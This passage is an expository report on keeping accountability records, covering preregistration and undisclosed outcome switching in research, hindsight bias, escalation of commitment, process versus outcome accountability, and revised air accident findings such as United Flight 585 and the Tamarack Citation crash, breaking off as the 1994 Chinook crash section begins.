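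Even a registered outcome can leave researchers plenty of room to choose what they report. Some registrations listed "health outcomes" when it would have been more useful to name the incidence of cardiac arrest. About a third of the estimates in preregistered papers were for outcomes that the registration did not mention, and in eight papers none of the main estimates were for registered outcomes. Brodeur and colleagues found only weak signs that specific wording reduced the pile-up. They counted any attached write-up as an analysis plan, however thin, so a detailed plan could have a larger benefit than they estimated.

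Brodeur and colleagues did not include the analysis of plans in their own preregistration, and they describe it as exploratory. They add that they can't prove they posted their plan before analysing any data, which illustrates why a time stamp on the plan alone is not always enough.

### Departures that readers never hear about

A plan written in advance can limit what authors report only if they follow it, and most depart from at least part of it. In *A registered report of preregistration practices*, Clayson, Carbine and colleagues searched for preregistered studies that record the brain's electrical activity. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, they found 385, of which 92 had led to a published paper. Only 15 of those papers (16%) followed every registered detail. On average, the papers matched 60% of what the researchers had registered.

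Authors can also hide a failed prediction by not publishing it. Some of the other 293 studies may be unpublished for this reason, though many may still be in progress. The registry at least lets outsiders know that these studies were planned, which nobody could learn from the journals.

Clayson told The Transmitter that the mismatches do not imply fraud. Busy researchers may leave out small changes they assume had no effect on the result. Some departures in *Comparing dream to reality* were small. In one study, the researchers planned to test 80 children, recruited an extra one by mistake, and said so in the paper.

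Claesen and colleagues started with 38 plans for articles that had earned a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They set aside 11 because they couldn't identify the final plan or because it lacked basic details, such as a sample size or a statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely, one disclosed every departure, and 24 contained at least one departure that the researchers did not fully disclose.

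| Part of the plan | Studies that disclosed all departures | Studies with undisclosed departures | Studies with no departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| Rules for excluding data | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Statistical analysis | 5 | 13 | 9 |

Authors were most open about departures in sample size, which a reader can spot by comparing two numbers. They were less open about departures in exclusions and analyses, which give them more scope to change the result. This could be because they were hiding convenient choices or because they had forgotten their own detailed rules. Claesen and colleagues made authors look worse by counting typing errors as departures, but better by recording no departure when a plan was too vague to be sure.

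These were some of the first psychologists to preregister, so later ones might have learned from their mistakes. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 300 plans with the resulting papers, published in 40 psychology journals between 2017 and 2020. The papers still often departed from their plans or didn't report and explain the differences. In related work, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues found the inconsistencies mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion rules. Researchers gave clearer descriptions of how they would measure their variables, and followed them more closely.

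The sports science papers from 2024 do not suggest much progress either. Bennett and colleagues found that in 93 of the 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis (69%), the original registration contained a different hypothesis or none. This helps explain why preregistration made so little difference to the share of supported hypotheses, since an author who can rewrite a hypothesis after seeing the data does not need to report that it failed.

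### Reporting switched outcomes to journals

In medicine, a group of outsiders tried to get departures from trial plans corrected. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline under which authors should report every outcome they specified in advance and explain any later change. The team took the planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began or, if there was none, from a registry entry. If authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported and did not question the reason.

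Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) fell short. Authors correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, an average of more than five per trial, without saying that these were new. The team wrote to the journal about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Only one trial received a formal correction to its outcomes, from the BMJ.

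| Journal | Trials | Trials with a protocol from before the start | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 86% | 96% | 0 of 20 |
| JAMA | 13 | 54% | 82% | 0 of 11 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 13% | 71% | 16 of 20 |
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 0% | 44% | 5 of 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 0% | 25% | 2 of 2 |

The journals with the most protocols available also had the best record on primary outcomes. Authors may report outcomes more accurately when readers can see a full protocol, or the team may have found more mismatches where it had to rely on registry entries, which some editors called outdated or vague. The figures for the BMJ and Annals are based on 4 and 9 primary outcomes, so they are weak evidence about those journals. The New England Journal had a good record on primary outcomes, but its authors correctly reported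 only 47% of secondary outcomes.

Several editors rejected the premise of the letters. The New England Journal replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that interested readers could compare the paper with the protocol, which had taken Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. JAMA and the New England Journal said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although their papers had included several unplanned ones. The editors of Annals wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". The team was asking authors only to declare changes, whereas the Annals argument is a good one against forbidding them.

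The editors had some reasonable grounds for caution. The letters followed a template, and JAMA complained that they were repetitive and short on detail, though it still published none after the team added the details and removed the repetition. The letters also did not show that the switches had misled anyone about a treatment. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately avoided that question, but they cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, eight of which examined the effect of switching. In those eight, switching favoured significant results in about half the trials.

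The team's own accuracy was good. It learned of two errors among the 756 discrepancies it reported, and acknowledged both publicly. The New England Journal gave journalists a critique of one of the team's letters. In it, the journal confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment, and so wrongly insisted that a paper it had published included an outcome that the paper had left out.

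### Vague, detailed and checked plans

A vague plan appears to restrain authors very little. In economics, trials with a bare registration looked no better than unregistered ones, and in sports science most authors could change or add a hypothesis without readers noticing. Such a plan may even do harm by giving a paper undeserved credibility. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that many economists do find papers more credible because of such plans, though they have only anecdotal evidence.

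Detailed plans probably help somewhat, but the evidence is a smaller pile-up in 44 economics papers whose authors chose to attach an analysis plan, and those authors may have been more scrupulous to begin with. Van den Akker's psychology studies had badges or prizes for preregistration but showed no drop in positive results. Better templates could make plans more precise. According to IOPS's *Olmo van den Akker*, a summary of van den Akker's doctoral thesis, fuller templates led to plans that others could reproduce more easily. But if nobody reads a plan, its precision mainly makes departures easier to find for anyone who checks later.

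The case for checking is stronger, but Registered Reports change several things at once. Researchers write a detailed plan, reviewers improve it and later compare it with the paper, and the journal commits in advance to publishing. To measure the effect of the check alone, a journal could randomly assign some preregistered submissions to a reviewer who compares the plan with the paper, and send the rest through ordinary review. Until someone does this, the gap between 44% and 96% is best read as the combined effect of all these changes, plus any difference in the hypotheses.

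The timing of the check and who does it probably matter a great deal. A reviewer of a Registered Report can hold up publication until the authors explain a departure from the plan. Goldacre's team could only write letters to editors who had already published the paper and had some interest in defending it. Brodeur and colleagues propose that economics journals check compliance with the plan, much as many already verify data. Because the journals reject most submissions, they could check only the papers they intend to publish. If the one to seven hours that Goldacre's team needed is typical, a check takes little time compared with a trial that took years to run.

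## Do people cling to old judgments or rewrite them in hindsight?

Almost everyone who consults an accountability record already knows how things turned out, as does a reviewer who compares a finished paper with its plan. Knowing the outcome changes what people think they or others could have foreseen. Keeping the original text guards against rewriting judgments in hindsight. But people who have put their name to a decision may keep defending it when they should give it up, and locking the judgment could encourage them to do so.

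### Foreseeing what has already happened

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias in a 1975 paper, later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true one, falsely for three of the groups. These four groups then estimated the same probabilities from the information in the passage.

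| Outcome | Average estimate with no outcome given | Average estimate by students who read that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In every one, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. They also differed in how relevant they found the evidence. The passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read of a British victory rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.1.

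An outcome can be a good reason to change an estimate. Someone who has seen four identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, can reasonably raise her estimate of their chances after they win a fifth. Fischhoff therefore asked another 80 students to ignore the outcome and answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know it. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of others who had not known the outcome. Those who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. An accident investigator faces much the same task when she asks what a pilot should have expected.

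People also misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao, on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the students recalled their estimates up to six months later, they overstated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened and understated the others.

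A 2004 meta-analysis by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. With an effect that size, there is about a 61% chance that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will rate it as more probable than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, compared with 50% without bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three direct repetitions of Fischhoff's work, two of which failed. The third, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome and found an effect of 0.60. The bias is probably real, since researchers have found it in many settings over fifty years, but its size varies a lot and an individual may not show it at all.

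### Judging a decision by its result

Hindsight bias concerns how likely an outcome seemed. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the person rating it knows exactly what risk the decision-maker was taking. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reported five studies of it. Undergraduates read about decisions under uncertainty, some medical and others about gambling for money. For example, a surgeon performed a risky heart operation, and the patient recovered in one version and died in another. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the surgeon had.

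In Baron and Hershey's research, people rated a surgeon's thinking as better, or the surgeon as more competent, when the patient recovered. Students who were asked whether outcomes should affect such ratings mostly thought they should not, but let outcomes affect their own ratings anyway.

The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, each of whom saw both good and bad outcomes. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it online with 692 people, showed each person only one outcome, and found the bias again. This design is closer to a real inquiry, where investigators see only the outcome that occurred.

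A judge who lacks information that the decision-maker had can learn something about the decision from a bad outcome. A patient's death, for example, might be the only sign that a surgeon ignored a warning in the scan. The participants in these experiments knew everything relevant, so they could learn nothing about the quality of the decision from the death.

The problem is harder for courts. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein, 2016) discusses a group of scientists and a former official who assessed the risk of an earthquake at L'Aquila, Italy, six days before one killed about 300 people. In 2012 a court sentenced the group to six years in prison for manslaughter. Bernstein suspects that the court overestimated what they could have known. An appeal court later cleared the scientists and reduced the official's sentence. The case is not a clear example of hindsight bias, however, because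 the prosecution mainly objected that the group had reassured residents too much, and an assessment can be careless even if no earthquake follows.

### How much a note made at the time helps

Suppose an engineer finds a small crack in a pump and decides to keep the pump running until the next inspection. She writes down the crack's length, that it has not grown for a year, and her estimate that the pump has a 3% chance of failing. If the pump then fails, she and her managers can read her estimate instead of having to remember or reconstruct how dangerous the crack had looked. Fischhoff's experiments show that their reconstruction would probably be too pessimistic.

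The note is less useful for deciding whether 3% was a reasonable estimate. The students in Fischhoff's study had the original passage, but knowing the outcome still changed which facts seemed important to them. The students in Baron and Hershey's study knew everything the surgeon knew and still rated the surgeon by the result. A complete record of the facts therefore does much more to correct people's memory than to correct their judgment.

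Recording the arguments on both sides probably helps more. Martin Davies reported in 1987 that people showed less hindsight bias after they got back the notes they had made before learning the outcome. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists were less biased if they first wrote down a reason why each possible diagnosis might be correct. Just warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. The engineer's note would be more useful to a later judge if she had also written down why the crack worried her and why she thought the case for running the pump was stronger.

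An organisation can also give the note to an engineer who doesn't know that the pump failed, and ask her what she would have done. This puts her in the position of Fischhoff's first group. The test works only if the organisation can separate the original note from later additions.

People may write notes mainly to protect themselves. An engineer who expects blame could list every imaginable danger, so that whatever happens she can point to a line that mentions it. Asking for probabilities makes this harder. If she puts the chance of failure at 30% for every pump, and only 3 in 100 fail, her estimates are useless as a record of what she thought.

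### Investing more in one's own mistake

Keeping the engineer's reasons on file could make her more reluctant to abandon them. In the best-known experiment on escalation of commitment, published in 1976, Barry Staw had 240 business students play a company's financial executive. Some chose which of two divisions should get an extra $10 million, while others read that somebody else had chosen. Both groups then saw five years of figures in which the chosen division had done either better or worse than the other, and divided another $20 million between the two.

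When a division failed after it was chosen, students gave it an average of $13.1 million if they had chosen it themselves and $8.9 million if someone else had. For successful divisions, the averages were $9.2 million and $8.4 million. Any extra money a failing division needs does not depend on who chose it, so Staw concluded that the students were trying to justify their first decision.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 people in Poland and did not find the same effect. Participants put slightly more money into successful projects, and it made no difference who had made the first decision. Few seem to have answered at random or out of boredom, since only 11% split the money equally.

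Białek and colleagues left out one step of Staw's experiment, in which the students who made the first choice wrote a short justification of it. They dropped it because Staw's hypothesis was about responsibility, and because writing a justification could also make people remember the case better. But a signed justification is the part of the experiment that most resembles an accountability record. Leaving it out might explain why the effect disappeared, which would mean that people cling to a decision because they wrote down their reasons for it. It is equally possible that there was little effect to find. An experiment that varied only the written justification could test which explanation is right.

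Other replications have also failed to fully support Staw. Besides the Polish failure, FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists one with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support from a preregistered study. Białek and colleagues recount that in earlier attempts, escalation appeared in simulated management decisions but not in a marketing task, and among German participants but not Chinese ones.

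Dustin Sleesman and colleagues combined the published research in a 2012 meta-analysis and found that people responsible for the first decision tended to escalate their commitment to it more. But their analysis could not include results that researchers never published, and most of the experiments predate the spread of preregistration in psychology. The recent failures to find this effect deserve more weight than a simple count would give them, because researchers published them despite finding little.

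When people do escalate, it may be because of how they interpret evidence rather than because they refuse to look at it. In experiments by Schultze (2012), people responsible for a failing decision did not search selectively for information that supported it, but they judged the information they found in favour of reinvesting, which partly explained why they escalated. If the engineer with the cracked pump behaved the same way, she would order the right tests and then read the results too favourably. Making her collect more evidence would not help much, but asking a colleague to interpret it might.

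### Justifying a view before and after stating it

In 1989, Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger examined whether it matters when people are asked to justify their views. They asked students for their thoughts and opinions on controversial political issues. Some students expected to justify their views to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they didn't know. Students wrote down their thoughts either before or after committing to an opinion.

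Students who had to justify their views to another person responded differently depending on whether they had already stated an opinion. Those who had not yet committed themselves shifted towards the other person's views if they knew that person's politics. If they did not know, they thought more self-critically, considering more sides of the question and anticipating objections. Students who had already stated an opinion became more rigid and mostly used their thoughts to defend it, which psychologists call defensive bolstering.

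In an interview in Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people expect questions from an audience they respect, do not know what that audience thinks, and do not feel pressed to justify what they have already said or done. An engineer usually knows whether her managers want the pump kept running, so she may write a more balanced note if she expects questions from an outside inspector whose opinion she cannot guess.

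These experiments measured what people wrote about their opinions, not whether a company shuts down a pump. But they suggest that records are more balanced when the engineer lists arguments for and against before she decides, because she has no position to defend yet. If a form instead requires her to justify her decision a week later, she will tend to give only the arguments that support it.

Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several ways of preventing escalation in 1992, using a decision about how to divide a marketing budget between two kinds of beer. Three of them reduced commitment to a losing product:

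- setting a minimum result in advance, below which the policy would change
- making failure less threatening to the person responsible
- telling people that others would judge how they made the decision.

Telling people that others would judge them by the results tended to increase their commitment. Setting a minimum result in advance is also a commitment, so it shows that writing something down can also make people more willing to change course. In the pump case, the engineer might write that operators must stop the pump if the crack grows beyond a stated length. She could then follow the rule without having to admit that her decision was wrong.

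Other psychologists later repeated the accountability parts of the experiment, keeping as close as they could to the original materials. They found no effect of either kind, even when they tried again with more participants and a stronger manipulation. They did not test minimum results in the same way, so the support for those is less contested, but it also comes from a single experiment of the same period.

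### Answering for the method or for the result

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the experimental literature, distinguishes accountability for process from accountability for outcome. Under the first, the engineer has to show that she measured the crack properly, considered the alternatives and weighed the evidence, while under the second she has to answer for whether the pump failed. At the time, most of the evidence favoured process accountability. People tended to think more carefully when they expected to answer for their reasoning, and seemed to become more defensive when they expected to answer for results.

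Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, explain how each kind of accountability can go wrong, using intelligence analysts as an example. A 2007 US directive judges analysts mostly by process. It requires them to describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, and either keep their analysis consistent over time or point out what has changed and why. These requirements are sensible, but analysts can satisfy them as a ritual, and may put their effort into looking rigorous to their superiors instead of understanding the world.

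People can also manipulate measures of results. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services, at a cost to the company. Analysts judged on accuracy could choose easier questions or relabel their errors as "almost right". Judging analysts by results can also be unfair, because a correct warning of an attack looks false if the government prevents the attack.

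*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes two standard excuses experts give for wrong predictions: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. Vague language makes both easier to use. An analyst who wrote that a government "might" fall could have meant a 10% or a 90% chance. If she wrote 90% and a rival wrote 20%, the record shows who was closer, though she can still insist that she was unlucky.

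An analyst can offer that defence after one miss, and it is often right. Suppose a careful analyst is right 80% of the time and a careless one 60%. The careless analyst is twice as likely to get any one question wrong, which is too little evidence to condemn anyone for a single miss. Over 137 independent questions, the careful analyst will be right about 110 times and the careless one about 82 times, and the careless one will hardly ever score higher by luck.

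In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a tournament to answer for their process, their outcomes, both or neither. For ten months from August 2014, the forecasters could estimate the probability of up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They gave written reasons and could change a forecast at any time before the question closed.

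Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others, and those who answered for outcomes did better than those who answered for process. The gap grew over time. Chang and colleagues had expected this because people who answer for outcomes are free to try new methods and drop those that fail, while people who answer for process tend to stick to approved ones. But forecasters who answered for process wrote explanations that helped other people forecast better. Forecasters who answered for both showed some of each benefit.

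Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, found a similar trade-off in a laboratory task where participants learned to make predictions from several imperfect clues. Participants held accountable for their process followed the rules too closely, while those held accountable for their outcomes departed from them too readily.

The forecasting results contradict the older warning about outcomes less than they seem to. The forecasters received many results, could revise every forecast without penalty for changing their minds, and were scored by a rule fixed in advance. An engineer whose pump fails gets one result, and the people judging her decision already know it. Outcome accountability is reasonable where an organisation can add up many comparable decisions, but for a rare accident, how the person made the decision is better evidence about it.

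### How far students can stand for investigators and managers

Most participants in these experiments were students who spent less than an hour on an invented or distant problem. Sluga notes in *Hour of Judgment*, a doctoral thesis on accountability, that laboratory studies of judgment often leave out the social consequences of a decision. Fischhoff's students had nothing to lose if they misjudged the Gurkhas. An accident investigator has experience, colleagues who can contradict her and months to work on the case, which could all reduce hindsight bias. But she also faces grieving families and a minister waiting for an explanation, which could increase it.

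Researchers have found hindsight bias in experts, including the neuropsychologists Arkes studied, so this evidence is easier to apply to professionals than the evidence on escalation. Escalation is harder to reproduce even among students, so an estimate of its size in a boardroom would be little more than a guess. Managers have careers and reputations to protect, which should make escalation worse. But organisations also review budgets, set deadlines and replace managers, which could limit it, and Staw's students experienced none of these checks.

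Experience of earlier mistakes also matters. In two experiments with innovation managers, published in 2026, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted with a failing project affected managers' later commitment differently from having abandoned a promising one. Laboratory studies of students with no such history cannot show this effect.

Staw and colleagues studied escalation outside the laboratory by following 132 Californian banks for nine years. They reported in 1997 that banks recognised and wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers changed. New managers had not approved the loans, so they could admit the losses more easily. They also had a reason to exaggerate the losses, because they could blame a large first-year write-off on their predecessors and make later years look better. Banks with many bad loans may also be more likely to replace their managers.

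Stakes also seem to affect learning. Morris and Moore's pilots were less self-critical when they answered to superiors, even in confidential reports. That result and the bank data both suggest that short experiments without real consequences could understate how strongly people defend themselves, though neither shows by how much.

### Fixing the reasons and reopening the conclusion

An organisation that wants to limit both biases can lock the record of what people knew and why they made their decision, while leaving the conclusion open to change. For the pump, it would lock the measurements, the 3% estimate, the arguments for and against, and the crack length at which operators must stop the pump. Nobody should alter these after the failure, because by then everyone's memory of them will be unreliable. The conclusion that the pump was safe to run should remain in the file with its date, but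 operators should stop relying on it as soon as there is good evidence against it.

It helps to record the conclusion about the pump separately from any conclusion about the engineer. Suppose that, before the failure, there was a 90% chance that her 3% estimate was right and a 10% chance that the crack was really dangerous, with a 50% risk of failure. The failure raises the probability that the crack was dangerous from 10% to about 65%. That is ample reason to inspect every similar pump, but much weaker evidence that she was careless. Whether she was careless depends on whether she could have detected the danger with the measurements she had.

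If the engineer writes down her reasons while she is still deciding, she is less likely to produce a one-sided defence. If somebody else then decides whether new evidence overturns her conclusion, her attachment to it does less harm. Rubin's worry that researchers become attached to a registered plan is another reason to have someone else judge a proposed departure from it. But the reviewer will know the outcome unless the organisation hides it, so using a separate reviewer reduces clinging without removing hindsight bias.

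None of the experiments tested this whole arrangement. The case for preserving original estimates is fairly strong, because people misremember them and can check a dated record. The case for having someone other than the author do the review is weaker, since it depends partly on escalation experiments that other researchers have struggled to repeat. Using a separate reviewer is still a sensible precaution where it costs little and a mistaken conclusion could injure someone.

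## How mistaken accident findings were corrected

Air accident findings are conclusions of that kind, and nobody knows how often they are wrong. Finding out would require reinvestigating a random sample of old crashes, but investigators go back only when something prompts them, such as a second crash, a company with money at stake or a family that refuses to give up. The famous reversals are therefore a selected sample. They can show what got a finding reopened and how long it had stood, but not what share of findings are mistaken. A wrong finding can go unnoticed if the crash never recurs and nobody contests the official cause.

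### United Airlines Flight 585

On 3 March 1991, a Boeing 737 was lining up to land at Colorado Springs when it rolled to the right, pitched nose down and hit the ground almost vertically, killing all 25 people on board. In December 1992, the NTSB reported that it "could not identify conclusive evidence" to explain the crash. The two explanations it considered most likely were a fault in the controls and a rotor, a rolling tube of air that can form when strong wind blows over mountains.

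The first investigation did look at the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail fin that swings an aircraft's nose left or right. Crews had reported that the aircraft swung to the right by itself on two flights in the week before the crash. Investigators suspected a loose wire, which could have moved the rudder by only two degrees. In July 1992 a pilot noticed abnormal rudder movement during a pre-flight check, which drew attention to a flaw in the valve that controls a 737's rudder. Investigators examined the valve from the wreckage and concluded that the flaw could have weakened the rudder but not reversed it. The Board knew of no rudder fault that the pilots could not easily have countered.

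Two later events led it to revise its finding. In September 1994 USAir Flight 427, also a 737, crashed near Pittsburgh and killed 132 people. In June 1996 the pilots of a third 737, Eastwind Airlines Flight 517, briefly lost control near Richmond, Virginia, but recovered and landed safely, which gave investigators an intact aircraft and a surviving crew.

NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (2001), the amended report on Flight 585, explains what they found. When a pilot presses a rudder pedal, a valve sends hydraulic fluid to one side or the other of a piston, which moves the rudder. The valve contains two metal slides, one inside the other. If the outer slide jammed, the inner one was supposed to move the opposite way and cancel its effect. But the valve could also fail like this:

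1. The outer slide sticks to the valve housing, away from its neutral position.
2. The pilot presses a pedal faster than the unit can respond.
3. The linkage inside the unit bends or twists, and the inner slide travels past the point where it should stop.
4. Fluid flows to the wrong side of the piston, so the rudder moves the opposite way to the pilot's command.
5. The rudder keeps going until the air pushing against it balances the hydraulic force.

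A pilot's instinct is to push harder on the pedal, which doesn't help. In a 1997 demonstration on a parked 737, one participant described the pedal pushing back as "unrelenting". With the outer slide jammed about a quarter of the way from neutral, the reversal ended only when the participant stopped pushing against the pedal, but with a jam about halfway, the reversal continued even after the participant stopped.

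Engineers discovered the reversal partly by chance. In October 1996 they chilled the unit from Flight 427 to about −40°F and injected hydraulic fluid at 170°F to test it under extreme temperatures. The outer slide jammed briefly, but observers saw no reversal. Boeing engineers then studied the data, jammed the slide of a new unit on purpose and found that the rudder could move the wrong way. In later tests, the units from Flight 427 and the Eastwind aircraft reversed more readily than a new one. In one direction, a jam at 12% or 17% of the slide's travel was enough to cause a reversal in those units, compared with 38% in the new one.

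These tests proved that the valve could reverse, but they did not establish what would make it jam in flight. The temperature difference between the fluid and the valve housing reached 180°F in the laboratory, but Boeing measured no more than about 13°F on a test flight in December 1996.

In March 1999 the NTSB named a rudder reversal as the most likely cause of all three events. Two years later it adopted the amended report on Flight 585, which gives the same cause as the report on Flight 427. The first finding had stood for just over eight years. After the revision, the NTSB said, three large-aircraft crashes in the agency's 34-year history still had no known cause. By then Boeing had redesigned the valve and replaced it on every 737 operating in the US, so the revision did more to correct the record of the crash than to protect passengers.

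The report is a fairly good example of an amended record. Vertical bars in the margin mark the text that resulted from the Flight 427 investigation, and the introduction describes the earlier finding and explains why the Board replaced it. The Board also made other corrections that the bars were not meant to mark, so a careful reader still needs the 1992 version.

### How strong was the evidence?

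Stephen Carbone, a former NTSB investigator, thinks the Board copied its conclusion from one crash to another. In *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned LXII*, a post on his website Aviation Lessons Unlearned, he calls the evidence connecting Flights 585 and 427 "sketchy, at best" and asks whether the Board ever tested the rudder parts from Flight 585.

It had examined them, but it could not run the decisive tests because the crash had damaged the unit too badly. The flight recorder stored five kinds of data, including airspeed, altitude and heading, but not the position of the rudder or how far the aircraft had rolled. Investigators therefore relied on computer simulations, adjusting the pilots' inputs and the wind until the simulated heading matched the recorded one.

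The best simulation with a rudder reversal matched the recorded heading to within one degree. But investigators also got a match without any rudder movement, by holding the control wheel to the right, and Boeing got one with an atmospheric rotor. The match was therefore not what Mayo calls a severe test of the rudder explanation, which could probably have passed it even if it was false.

The Board had better reasons for rejecting the alternatives. The simulation without any rudder movement required the pilots to fly into the ground when a simple turn of the wheel would have saved them. Boeing's explanation required a rotor that followed the aircraft down and strengthened to 1.8 radians per second, but the strongest rotor documented in the area reached about 0.05. The low pressure inside such a rotor should also have disturbed the recorded airspeed and altitude, but investigators found no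 sign of this.

Ruling out the known alternatives would prove the remaining explanation only if the list of alternatives were complete. The NTSB also concluded that a valve could jam "without leaving any obvious physical evidence". That explains why investigators found no marks from a jam, but it also means the wreckage could not confirm one. The strongest evidence is still that three aircraft with the same type of valve behaved in similar ways. The Board's own wording was "most likely", and the evidence probably does not support a stronger conclusion.

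Carbone also argues that the Board gave up too early in 1992, and that asking for outside help might have prevented the crash of Flight 427. He is wrong that the 1992 report blamed a rotor, since the Board left both explanations open. But an earlier discovery was possible. Boeing eventually found the reversal by jamming a new valve, and somebody could have tried that in 1992 without waiting for another crash. This doesn't show that the investigators were careless, because the right test is much easier to think of once the answer is known.

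### A manufacturer's petition

The Board changed its finding on Citation N525EG in the opposite direction, from a definite cause to an undetermined one. The small business jet crashed in Indiana on 30 November 2018, killing everyone on board. It had winglets made by Tamarack Aerospace. These upturned wing tips save fuel but put extra load on the wings, so they come with small movable panels to relieve it. If only one panel moves, the aircraft can roll.

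In November 2021 the Board concluded that the panel on the left wing had deployed by itself, for reasons it could not determine, and that the pilot had been unable to recover. AOPA reported that the Board's evidence included contact marks suggesting that the device that moves the panel was fully extended when the jet hit the ground.

Tamarack petitioned in January 2022, and the Board replied in February 2024. The new cause is that the pilot could not regain control after a roll that began for unknown reasons. AIN's *NTSB Revises Probable Cause for Citation Accident* goes through the main points in dispute:

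| Evidence | What Tamarack argued | What the Board decided |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the left actuator | It was only partly extended at impact | New examination found marks matching several positions, so the evidence could not settle the question |
| Six bent pins in the control unit | The impact bent them | Possible, but they could have been bent earlier |
| The autopilot disconnecting | The jet was rolling too slowly for the winglets to have caused this | The data were too imprecise to tell |
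| A similar roll in the UK in 2019 | A loose screw caused it, and the Indiana jet had no such fault | The Board removed its reference to the UK event |

The jet had no flight data recorder, so investigators had to estimate its movements from position signals and cockpit sounds.

Tamarack had a great deal to gain from a reversal. The US aviation regulator had grounded all 91 aircraft with the company's system in May 2019, and Tamarack filed for bankruptcy soon afterwards, according to AOPA's *NTSB reverses findings that pinned fatal accident on Tamarack winglets*. By the time the Board ruled, Tamarack had settled the legal claims from the crash, but its reputation was still at stake.

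A company like this will probably petition whether the finding is right or wrong, so an outsider can learn very little from the fact that it petitioned. How much she can learn from a successful petition depends on how readily the Board grants them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finding has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the Board grants 60% of petitions against wrong findings and 10% of petitions against sound ones, a successful petition raises that chance to 60%. If the Board instead grants 40% of petitions against sound findings, the chance rises only to about 27%.

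Nobody has published these rates for the NTSB, but an outsider can read its reasons. The Board rejected its own earlier conclusion, but it also rejected Tamarack's claims about the actuator's position and the autopilot. If it had been giving in to pressure, it would more likely have cleared the winglets. It seems instead to have decided that its earlier conclusion was too strong and replaced it with a weaker one.

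The Board's treatment of the UK event is harder to defend. In its first report, the Board mentioned that aircraft with the Tamarack system had rolled unexpectedly on five earlier occasions, including the one in the UK. The Board agreed that this statement was accurate but removed it because readers might infer that a loose screw had caused the Indiana crash. It could have kept the statement and added that nobody had found a loose screw in the Indiana jet. Someone who reads only the revised analysis may never learn about the five earlier events.

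It is also unclear whether the right people made the decision. In *Aviation Accidents and Lessons Unlearned LXXVII*, Carbone objects that the petition went to Board members, who are presidential appointees and usually not engineers. Tamarack's president told AOPA that a new investigator had looked at the case "with fresh eyes". Both accounts can be true, because a new investigator can do the technical work before the members vote. Carbone also points out that if the winglets did not cause the roll, something else did, and nobody has found or fixed it.

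Successful petitions could leave the record biased even if every one of them is justified. Suppose 10 findings wrongly blame manufacturers and 10 wrongly blame dead pilots. Manufacturers can pay for engineers and lawyers, so they get eight of their findings corrected, while the pilots' families get two. The record now contains half as many errors, but eight of the remaining 10 blame pilots. The father in the Joshi case petitioned against a finding that his daughter had most likely caused the crash that killed her, and he lost.

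### The Chinook crash on the Mull of Kintyre

The families of two British pilots eventually won a campaign that lasted about 16 years. On 2 June 1994, a Royal Air Force Chinook helicopter was carrying 25 intelligence and security specialists from Northern Ireland to a conference in Scotland when it flew into a cloud-covered hillside on the Mull of Kintyre. All 25 passengers and the four crew died. The helicopter had no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder.

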